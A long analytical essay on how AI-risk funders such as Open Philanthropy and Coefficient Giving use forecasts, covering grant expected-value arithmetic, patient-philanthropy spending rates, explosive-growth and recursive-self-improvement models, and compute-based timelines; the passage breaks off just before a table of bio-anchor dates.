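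For AI risk, Acemoglu's point about measurement matters more than the charge of ignoring politics, since AI risk donors already fund policy work. In global health, a donor who preferred bed nets to political reform could say that only the nets had a measured effect. A donor who accepts a guessed probability of catastrophe can't use that defense. A guess about how a regulator or company board will behave is no less scientific than a guess about when transformative AI will arrive, so the lack of hard data alone can't explain why such donors would fund work on one and not the other.

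### Development economics returns

Coefficient Giving returned to the concerns of development economics in its call for projects on health and wellbeing under transformative AI, which opened on June 19, 2026. Deena Mousa, the program officer who announced the call, wrote that funders should still judge such work by who benefits and how much, what it costs, and what else the money could have done. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa 2026) refers projects on extinction-level threats to the organization's AI fund. The call's budget of $10 million to $30 million is at most 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year.

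Growth economics shapes the scenarios. In one, AI drives explosive economic growth, usually defined as about ten times today's rate. This would make ending poverty technically possible, but would not guarantee that the poor share in the gains. In another, AI takes over call-center and outsourced software work, and poor countries lose a path to development that others have followed.

Many of the sample projects in Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* are about institutions. One would study how governments can raise taxes as income from labor shrinks, with case studies in three or four countries. Another would help regulators who oversee automated hiring, and a third would do "political-economy" work to design a global institution that brings AI's benefits to the poor. A proposed boot camp would take doctoral students in political science and public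 health as well as economics. These projects address concerns close to those Acemoglu raised in 2015, and the money would now come from the funder that grew out of GiveWell.

Coefficient Giving also relaxed its expectations about quantifying impact. Mousa pointed applicants to a guide on the subject but said nobody expected them to do anything like it in their proposals. Coefficient Giving still applies the importance, neglectedness and tractability test and is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact. One of the smaller projects on offer, at under $100,000, is to work out how cost-effectiveness analysis should change if transformative AI arrives, for example by giving health a different weight relative to income.

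## The funders' case for research that yields forecasts

AI risk donors say they pay for growth models and research on compute trends because the results help them decide what to fund. They have to choose when to spend, what to spend on, and how much warning to plan for, and those choices depend on when transformative AI arrives and how fast it spreads through the economy. If growth and compute research can estimate both, donors would want its dated forecasts, which can be checked against events, whatever they think of economists.

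### Open Philanthropy's stated reasons

The argument goes back to 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky called a 20-year window urgent for a philanthropist, because philanthropy often works by helping organizations and fields grow, which can take a very long time to pay off. He put the chance of transformative AI within that window at 10 percent or more. He wrote that if he had thought the chance negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area but would have ranked it lower.

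Karnofsky had only moderate confidence in the 10 percent figure, but he considered a figure of 1 percent or more highly robust. If a grant helps only if AI arrives within 20 years, its expected benefit is ten times greater at 10 percent than at 1 percent, which is a good reason to pay for research on when AI will arrive.

Davidson (2021), an Open Philanthropy staff member, wrote in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that "a working timeline for TAI helps us prioritize between our cause areas" (TAI is transformative AI). His colleague Cotra had estimated about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100, defining it as AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. Davidson thought these were high probabilities for an extraordinary claim, so he used economics to check them. He looked for strong economic reasons to expect growth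 of about 3 percent a year until 2100, which would have ruled out explosive growth and therefore transformative AI as Cotra defined it, but he found none.

This check works only because Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 Open Philanthropy post, describes a case that a growth model would miss. If the United States and Russia used even narrow and limited AI systems to automate parts of nuclear command, an accidental war could follow and do harm on the scale of the industrial revolution. The post offers this as an unlikely worst case, but it shows that AI could cause a catastrophe without fast growth.

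Karnofsky also worried that sudden progress would leave society less able to anticipate the risks and adapt to them. Davidson's later report on takeoff speed estimates how long AI would take to go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. A donor who expects that to take ten years can wait for early effects before funding emergency measures, but one who expects it to take a year has to fund them in advance. Open Philanthropy's staff grouped these reports under the question "by when?" in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, and added that the organization has no institutional view on AI because they often disagree.

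### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that the right grants depend on when powerful AI will arrive. The host of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, made the same assumption when introducing Cotra in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), saying that anyone who wants to shape powerful AI needs to know when it might appear. But Karnofsky had concluded by 2016 that a substantial amount of technical work was worth doing however long AI took. A donor whose best options are all work of that kind has little use for a forecast, except perhaps to decide how fast to spend.

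Karnofsky once gave significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that current technical work would be irrelevant. That argument is much weaker if transformative AI may arrive within 20 years. Forecasts of its timing can therefore affect whether a whole type of grant makes sense, as well as how it ranks against others.

A second assumption is that timing is among the main things a donor doesn't know. In its governance post, Open Philanthropy describes a different problem, which it calls sign uncertainty, where a donor doesn't know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

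The post shows how this uncertainty affects the value of a $1 million grant. A grant with a 40 percent chance of creating 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the chance of doing nothing is instead 40 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. Knowing when AI will arrive would not settle whether a regulation drives developers abroad. A political economist would probably be more help with that question than a growth model.

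Open Philanthropy concluded that it should fund research on how AI may develop, which capabilities could transform society, and which intermediate goals would help. Compute trends are relevant mostly to the first topic, and growth models to the second. Any social science could contribute to the third. The grants listed in the post include Thompson's first at MIT and a 2016 grant to George Mason University for the economist Robin Hanson, but also several to researchers in security and foreign policy.

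The most obvious objection is that nobody can forecast AI well enough to act on the result. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that others in AI governance had understandable reasons to avoid the subject, including that AI developments "may be impossible to forecast even in broad strokes." *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online post that uses Cotra's report as its main example, is more hostile. It claims that Open Philanthropy and its allies had bad timelines, reached them by invalid reasoning, and let them control funding at the expense of saner views. The post accepts the funders' claim that forecasts influence funding, but implies that a donor may do worse with a poor forecast than with none.

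The funders' best reply is that numbers make such mistakes easier to find. In explaining why it had a forecasting fund, Coefficient Giving pointed out that "probably" might mean a 60 or a 90 percent chance, and that vague judgments make it hard to know whose predictions to trust. Its grantmakers often write down probabilities for how their own grants will turn out. Critics could attack Cotra's estimate because she had published a specific number. A donor who says only that AI might arrive in the coming decades is much harder to correct. Numbers help less, though, when the event is decades away or would leave nobody to check the forecast.

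### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a donor can afford one of two grants. Grant A prepares governments for an AI emergency in the next few years, and is worth 10 units of good if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise. Grant B trains doctoral students, and is worth 4 units if AI arrives late and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that AI arrives early, then:

- expected value of A = 10 × *p*
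- expected value of B = 4 × (1 − *p*)

These are equal when 14 × *p* = 4, or when *p* is about 29 percent. B is the better choice below that probability, and A is better above it.

| Probability of early arrival | Value of A | Value of B | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.2 | B |
| 40% | 4.0 | 2.4 | A |
| 70% | 7.0 | 1.2 | A |

If the threshold for acting lies between 20 and 40 percent, a forecast that moves from 20 to 40 percent changes the decision, but a bigger revision from 40 to 70 percent does not.

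The same arithmetic gives the value of research before it is done. If a donor starts at 30 percent and expects a study to move that estimate to 20 or 40 percent with equal chances, the donor would pick A without the study, for a value of 3.0. With the study, the donor would pick B half the time, for 3.2, and A the other half, for 4.0, which averages 3.6. The study adds 0.6 units, a fifth of the grant's value. A donor who starts at 55 percent and expects a study to move the estimate to 40 or 70 percent would choose A after either result. The average is 5.5 with or without the study, so the study adds no value.

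The result is less stark in practice because donors can usually split their money, and each extra dollar on a project tends to do less good than the one before. If the benefit of each grant grew with the square root of its budget, the best share for A would be 28 percent at a probability of 20 percent, 74 percent at 40 percent, and 97 percent at 70 percent. Every change in the forecast would then shift some money. Thresholds also differ between decision-makers, so a published forecast that is useless to one donor may change a government's decision.

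Coefficient Giving applied similar reasoning in its call for forecasting tools. It asked for "action-guiding" forecasts and said that a change in a candidate's chance of winning an election from 45 to 60 percent has no clear implications for most people's decisions. It said conditional forecasts, such as emissions under a particular carbon tax, will often be more relevant. By that standard, forecasting the date of transformative AI is less useful than forecasting the probability of a catastrophe with and without a particular law. But forecasting a law's effect requires knowledge of how companies and regulators behave, so a funder that took the standard seriously would need more than growth and compute research.

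### The governance call's criteria

In the first stage of Coefficient Giving's AI governance call, staff mainly judged applicants on their theory of change (how the project would reduce catastrophic risk), track record and strategic judgment. Strategic judgment included being "scope sensitive", which means giving a problem weight in proportion to its size, so that a danger to a billion people counts for far more than a danger to a thousand. It also included reasoning transparency, which means setting out the evidence for a claim and one's confidence in it clearly enough for a reader to check.

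The call also suggested testing a research project by asking whether any of its most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. This test turns the grant A and grant B example into a rule for applicants.

Forecasters can meet these standards easily. They can express their confidence as a probability, estimate the scale in deaths or output, and use a threshold to show what would change. But research can also meet the standards without numbers. An ethnographer who found that staff at AI companies routinely stop reporting safety problems before a launch would give a funder a reason to trust voluntary commitments less, and could explain the evidence as openly as any modeler.

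Other parts of the call may have had more effect on who applied. In an earlier version, Coefficient Giving gave seven examples of research it might fund. The first was a study of compute trends, and others covered chips, regulation and tort law, but none was about the economics of growth. The suggested reading included a review of AI timelines and Davidson's takeoff report, and the funder said that familiarity with its broad perspective would probably improve an applicant's odds. It usually preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and to work with established research institutions. A researcher working alone would probably cost less than that, so the preferred grant size may have hurt a lone anthropologist's chances more than her method did, and it would have hurt a lone economist's chances too.

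### Spending now or later

Economists have studied when to spend money, and Philip Trammell wrote some of this work specifically for donors. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) sets out the choice between funding projects now and investing the money to fund later ones. Investing can look very attractive over long periods. An interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, gives the example of $1,000 that earns 5 percent a year and becomes $17 million after 200 years.

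Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, begins with a textbook problem in which a single household spends a fixed sum over time. The best plan is to spend a constant fraction of whatever remains each year:

fraction spent = *r* − (*r* − *δ*) / *γ*

Here *r* is the return on investments and *δ* is the discount rate, or how much less the household values a benefit for each year it has to wait. *γ* measures how quickly extra spending at any one time loses value. With a 5 percent return, a *γ* of 2 and no discounting, the fraction is 2.5 percent a year. If the discount rate is also 5 percent, it is 5 percent.

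A donor can use the formula to turn an AI forecast into a spending rate by making two strong assumptions, that AI is equally likely to arrive in any year and that money left over when it arrives does no good. The annual chance of arrival then acts as a discount rate. If AI has an even chance of arriving within 30 years, the annual chance is about 2.3 percent, and the donor should spend about 3.7 percent of the fund each year. If the even chance comes within five years, the annual chance is about 14 percent and the spending rate rises to 9.4 percent. Growth forecasts also matter, because the donor would have a reason to hold some money back if AI made investments grow enormously and there were still useful work to fund afterward.

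Trammell is mainly interested in what happens when two donors with different degrees of patience fund the same cause. In the simplest outcome, the impatient donor pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient donor pays for everything after it. The impatient donor also gains by moving first, because it can spend sooner, knowing that the patient one will cover later needs. Differences in patience are common among effective altruists. In a survey that Trammell cites, 44 percent of the 377 people who answered said they did not discount future benefits just because they come later, while 10 percent discounted them by 5 percent a year or more.

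He applies the model to laws that would make charitable funds pay out a minimum share each year, such as a bill introduced in the United States Senate in 2021. If impatient donors control most of the money for a cause, such a rule would harm a small patient donor almost as much as losing its entire budget. This result applies imperfectly to AI risk because the model has an infinite horizon, while transformative AI might impose a deadline, and because the field's largest donor is not small.

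Bouchard (2025) challenges the case for waiting on other grounds in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagining a gift of $10 billion to poor people who could invest it in an index fund themselves. If they would rather spend the money now, a donor who invests it on their behalf seems to be overriding their judgment. This is a good objection to delaying cash transfers, but it has less force for AI risk, because the people a donor hopes to protect cannot buy that protection individually.

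Donors also need a standard for comparing a grant today with one they might make years from now. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Cotra said she was trying to work out how much existential risk reduction the "last long-termist dollar" would buy, meaning the least valuable dollar that donors focused on the long-run future would expect to spend. A grant is worth making now if it does more per dollar than that; otherwise, the money is better saved. Estimating the value of the last dollar requires a view on when the spending would have to end, which depends on AI timelines.

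These ideas help explain recent decisions by smaller funds. In *Closing the LTFF*, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said they were spending down its remaining balance, and remarked on how fast AI had progressed. They would directly oversee the spending of up to three-quarters of the money, and the rest would go to the successor fund's first grants. EA Funds, like Coefficient Giving, is preparing for a wave of new philanthropic money. A fund that expects richer donors to follow has good reason to spend early, as the impatient donor does in Trammell's model.

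## How the explosive-growth models work

A donor choosing between preparing for an early AI emergency and training students for a later one needs to estimate how likely AI is to arrive early, and growth models are one source of such estimates. Modelers start with an equation for how research effort improves technology, then ask what changes once AI does the research. Most use the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In that model, growth comes from people having ideas, but it cannot continue for long unless the number of people looking for ideas keeps rising.

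### The idea equation

In the semi-endogenous model, technology improves at a rate that depends on research effort and on how advanced technology already is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, or how much people get out of a given set of inputs, and *R* is research effort, which has usually meant the number of researchers. The full equation also has a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

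Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate *n* each year. The research term then grows at λ*n*, while the technology term shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology. Growth is steady only when the two cancel, which happens when technology grows at λ*n*/β. If λ/β is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent a year. If technology were growing by 3 percent, ideas would be getting harder to find faster than the added researchers could offset, and growth would slow toward 2 percent. If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would fade toward zero.

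The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or *r* (unrelated to the investment return in Trammell's spending formula). It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, research effort grows twice as fast as technology, so each doubling of effort brings half a doubling of technology, and *r* is 0.5. One way to estimate *r* from past data is therefore to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort.

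For the economy as a whole, the usual estimate of the returns to research is about one third, which means an economy has to multiply its research effort by about eight to double its technology. The estimate comes from 2020 work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses it as a baseline.

### When AI does the research

The equation behaves differently when the researchers are AI systems. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does per unit of compute. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is therefore compute multiplied by efficiency, and if compute stays fixed, effort rises in step with *A*. Substituting this into the idea equation gives:

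growth rate of A = (a constant) × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up when *r*, the ratio λ/β, exceeds 1, because each improvement then adds more research effort than the next one requires. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

If λ is 1, an *r* of 1.2 gives a β of 0.83. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 12 percent, so the next doubling takes 0.89 times as long. An *r* of 0.8 gives a β of 1.25, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes a year.

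| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.7 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| 5th | 7.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10th | 4.2 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten | 6.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A modest difference in *r* moves that milestone by 18 years, so a donor would want to know whether the true value is above or below 1. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, an *r* of 1.2 would still mean acceleration, but each doubling would take 0.94 times as long as the last, so growth would speed up much more gradually.

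With an *r* of 1.2 and a λ of 1, the intervals between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. Mathematicians call the point where the curve becomes vertical a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field literally expects one, and treats it as a sign that some other force must take over before that date.

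One such force is what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to build a better AI and put it to work on the next one. In the example, the 23rd doubling would have to take less than a month. If training and testing a new system takes longer than that, the curve cannot keep steepening as the equation requires. By then, though, the software would already be about four million times as efficient as at the start.

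Ord also shows that growth can be superexponential, with a rate that keeps rising, without ever reaching a singularity. The usual equation can't produce such growth because it makes the speed of improvement a fixed power of *A*, but a slightly different equation gives growth that is faster than any exponential.

He also cautions that *A* in these models measures efficiency. The models describe a rapidly growing number of AI researchers of the same ability, which he calls a labor explosion, and leave out AI systems getting smarter. He thinks this makes them something of a lower bound. That seems reasonable, since developers could pursue both kinds of improvement, but the omission also means nobody has really modeled the intelligence explosion that worries many AI risk donors.

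### The same loop in economic history

In these equations, AI plays the part that people once played. A larger population had more ideas, those ideas improved farming, and better farming fed more people, who had more ideas. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research nonprofit Forethought, illustrates this with the doubling times of the human population. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million and about 660 years to double again. The next three doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years.

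The development economist Michael Kremer modeled this loop in 1993. In 2020, David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The curve was roughly hyperbolic, so it goes to infinity at a finite date, and his central estimate of that date was around 2047.

Funders have good reasons not to plan around that date. Nobody collected output statistics for most of those twelve thousand years, so much of the data is reconstructed, and researchers dispute how reliable it is and how closely a smooth acceleration fits it. The loop also stopped working because families had fewer children as countries grew richer. Extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a fairly constant rate.

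Davidson's 2021 report explains why AI might restart this feedback loop. If capital can do the work of labor, extra output can buy more chips and machines, which supply more workers and more ideas, just as extra food once supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson defined explosive growth as annual growth in world output above 30 percent. He gave it a tentative 30 percent probability this century, assuming people develop sufficiently advanced AI. The figure was his overall judgment after comparing many growth models.

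Roodman's curve and Davidson's argument support each other less than they may seem to. The long-run data suggest that a loop of this kind can accelerate growth over many centuries, but they don't show whether or when AI systems will be able to replace human researchers.

### Automating production as well as research

Software is a small part of the economy, so a donor who cares about AI's wider effects also needs to know how faster technological progress affects output. Trammell and Korinek's review compares models in which machines take over the production of goods, research, or both.

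Automating production has the more reliable effect. If machines can do all the work of making things, including more machines, growth is no longer limited by the number of workers. If the machines also improve at a steady rate, growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number in one year and triple in the next.

Scarce land and natural resources would slow this down, though perhaps not by much, since they account for less than 5 percent of income today. In a version of the model with a 5 percent resource share and constant technological progress, automation multiplies the long-run growth rate by more than ten. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, output would grow by about 1.5 percent a year before automation and 20 percent after it, which is still below Davidson's 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

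Automating research alone has a much less certain effect. If *r* is one third and people still do the rest of the work, the long-run growth rate of technology rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, technology would improve by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

Growth could still be very rapid for a time before it settled down. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now. The chips' total computing capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months.

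When machines do both research and production, the condition for superexponential growth is easier to meet:

r + α > 1

Here α (alpha) measures how much output rises when the economy has more capital, and it is about one third today. The condition is easier to meet because better technology raises output, part of that output buys more machines, and those machines do more research. With α at one third, *r* would have to exceed two thirds, about double the economy-wide estimate. If automation raised α to 0.95, *r* would only have to exceed 0.05.

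The AI risk debate therefore contains two different predictions. One is an explosion in software alone, which could happen on existing chips, within a few companies, but requires an *r* above 1. The other is an explosion in the whole economy, which can happen with a much lower *r*, but only once machines can do nearly all physical and mental work.

In some growth models, adding researchers raises growth much less. If research depends on experiments that have to happen one after another, the growth rate may have a ceiling that more researchers cannot raise. In other models, companies invest in an invention because they expect to profit from it until someone improves on it. If improvements came ever faster, those profits would disappear and companies would have no reason to invest. Trammell and Korinek accept that such forces could stop automated research from producing explosive growth. They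 add that useful information may come only from real economic activity, in which case even millions of AI researchers as capable as Einstein would have to wait for it.

They also help explain why someone worried about catastrophe would study growth. They say people on both sides of the debate treat AI's capacity to produce rapid growth as a rough measure of its capacity to do damage. But they warn that an explosion driven by software alone could accelerate while barely showing up in ordinary economic statistics. A donor who accepts that has a reason to fund measurements inside AI research, since output figures might change too late.

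### The review that Open Philanthropy supported

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) covers three arguments for explosive growth and nine objections. Erdil and Besiroglu were both affiliated with Epoch, and they thank Open Philanthropy for supporting the project. They use the same condition as Trammell and Korinek, in different notation, and find that with an *r* of 0.32, growth becomes superexponential if α is above 0.68.

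They also try to derive explosive growth from the number of AI workers alone, without technological progress. They start from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, running that much computation for a year costs about $15,000. An economy in which AI did the work of people would then grow by more than 30 percent a year if it saved and invested at least 20 percent of its output, as Western countries have done in the past.

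The result is quite sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. By their formula, a cost of $30,000 would require a saving rate of about 32 percent. At $150,000, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The $15,000 figure assumes software as efficient as the brain, and a tenfold error in that assumption would overturn the conclusion at constant prices.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They caution against high confidence because the estimate applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. They consider many of the objections weak or unquantified. They take regulation more seriously, but note that using it to hold back growth would generally require lasting coordination between countries.

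Their review briefly discusses the institutional account of growth associated with Acemoglu. They suggest giving some weight to the view that institutions matter more than ideas and population, and being somewhat less sure that adding AI workers would produce explosive growth. They prefer the semi-endogenous model because it fits several broad facts, such as that growth sped up in poor agricultural societies but not in the late twentieth century, when population growth was slowing. These facts are reasonable support for the model as an account of history, but donors can't learn from it whether governments would allow AI to replace most workers, which is a question for political economists.

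### Feedback between technologies

AI research depends on chips as well as software, and better software helps engineers design better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek, treats the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. They use "explosive" to mean superexponential, so their condition concerns whether growth keeps speeding up, not whether it passes 30 percent a year.

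Ideas tend to get harder to find, but two channels work against this. One runs through technology, as when better software leads to better chips, which run more AI researchers. The other runs through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if together they are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's note gives a simpler version, based on early work by Halperin and Houlden, in which the test is whether the *r* values of the feedback loops involved add up to more than 1. A software loop with an *r* of 0.8 would die out alone, but a chip design loop contributing 0.3 would raise the total to 1.1.

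Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of the work in other sectors automated, the model reached a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks, meaning tasks AI cannot do that hold back the rest, do not change this result as long as automation advances fast enough.

The six-year figure is the kind of dated result expected from forecast-ready research. But the six years begin only when AI can do all software research, and that starting date has to come from another forecast. The simulation also assumes that people let the process run. A donor could reasonably use the result to decide how much to prepare for a few years between full automation of AI research and very rapid change.

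### Estimates of the returns to research

Estimates of *r* vary widely between fields, as the table shows.

| Field | r | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 0.33 | Trammell and Korinek |
| Whole economy, corrected for researcher ability | about 0.6 | Trammell and Korinek |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Forethought |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | Forethought |
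| AI software, overall | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Forethought |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 | Forethought |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | Trammell and Korinek |

The corrected figure for the whole economy is based on the argument that researchers' average ability fell as more people entered research. Developers could avoid this decline by running many copies of their best AI model. The semiconductor figure reflects Moore's Law, the doubling of chip efficiency roughly every 18 months, which the industry achieved while its research workforce grew only a fifth as fast. The figure would be too high if the industry had benefited from progress elsewhere.

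The range for AI software, 0.4 to 3.6, covers almost every outcome a donor might care about. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, an *r* of 0.4 means the third doubling takes eight years. At 3.6, the model reaches its singularity in about two and a half years. The central estimate of 1.2 was adjusted upward because better software also makes AI more capable, and downward because researchers need compute for experiments. Another review, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, suggested a range of 0.5 to 2 for today's *r* after allowing for limited compute.

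Forethought used such evidence to estimate the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration without help from the others. Its estimates were roughly 50 percent for software improvements, 65 percent for chip design, and 80 percent for robots building chips, and roughly 90 percent for all three loops together. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles, which Forethought acknowledges would lower the probabilities.

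The probabilities depend on a good deal of judgment. For chip design, the note starts with an *r* of about 5, from Davidson's work on takeoff speed. It cuts this to 3 because thinking is perhaps 60 percent of the research input, doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI, and then lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements will run out. Even large mistakes in these steps would probably leave *r* above 1. The software estimate has much less room for error, and it matters most for the scenario in which a few AI companies gain a lead using chips they already own.

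### How strong the loop is now

The most careful recent attempt to measure the software loop is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where "recursive self-improvement" means AI's contribution to building better AI. Its nine authors include Trammell and Halperin, and two of them work at METR. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

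1. The returns to research, *r*.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

They set *r* to 1 because AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and they assume, based on growth in company staff and chips, that research effort has also tripled each year. Using Epoch's index of AI capabilities and its data on compute, they estimate that doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.

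With an *r* of 1, keeping up the pace after each doubling takes twice the research effort. Those 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 percent per point. From engineers' reports of their own productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9 percent per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half. The product of the three quantities is roughly 0.6, and they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although it appears to be strengthening.

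The conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If the other inputs stay the same, the tenfold figure raises *r* to 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, which would mean acceleration is already sustaining itself. The 1.5 figure lowers the product to about 0.2.

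The 9 percent is the weakest number. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for one of its models. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for their own research, and this is among the data they most want the companies to release. In a July note (METR 2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

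They also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI may become excellent at tasks with easily checked results, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at most other work. AI research would then accelerate while the wider economy barely changed. That could still be an emergency for someone worried about dangerous systems, even without explosive growth.

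Opinions differ more outside economics departments. Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That would put its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used here, far below Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6.

METR has since studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks and concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

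The METR study is consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak, because a company can double its pace once while also buying more chips, yet be unable to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. But the study also fits the suggestion that the loop has been getting stronger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration.

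Sceptics replied that Anthropic's progress seems to depend on compute spending that is growing even faster, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee. METR had considered extra compute and ruled it out as the cause of the speed-up. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the public version, so a donor who wanted to use either result would have to take METR's word for it.

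## Compute trends and forecasts: methods and track record

The growth models start from the point where AI can do research, so a donor who wants to know when that will happen needs another method. AI risk donors have mostly relied on compute forecasts, which compare how fast developers are adding computing power with an estimate of how much transformative AI will need. The best-known forecasts are now old enough to be partly checked.

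### How a compute forecast works

The key quantity is effective compute, which is the number of operations used to train an AI system, adjusted for how well the training software uses them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, breaks down the effective compute of the largest training run this way:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

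Because the three factors multiply, their annual growth rates multiply too. Suppose cheaper hardware and bigger budgets together make training compute grow fivefold each year, while better algorithms make each operation count for three times as much. Effective compute then grows 15-fold each year. If transformative AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest run, the wait is:

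log(1,000,000) / log(15) ≈ 5.1 years

If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow 30-fold a year and the wait would be 4.1 years, only a year shorter. If the requirement were ten million times today's level, the wait at the 15-fold rate would be only about ten months longer. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the requirement and still produce a useful date, as long as growth stays fast.

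Growth in compute may slow. *Takeoff speeds update*, an online post that reruns Davidson's model with newer data, says companies have been spending about 2.5 times as much on training hardware each year as the year before. They can keep that up until around 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for the next generation of systems. The post therefore assumes that growth slows from 2025. Forecasts that put transformative AI beyond 2030 depend heavily on how sharply growth slows.

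### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. It gave six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she put 90 percent of the weight on these and kept 10 percent for the chance that all of them were too low.

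For the years after 2025, she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's output. Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her report, puts actual growth at a factor of 10.7 a year, based on Epoch's data.

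The table shows when training runs would reach each anchor at these two rates. The dates come from a simple calculation that starts from the roughly 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, and ignores the spending cap.

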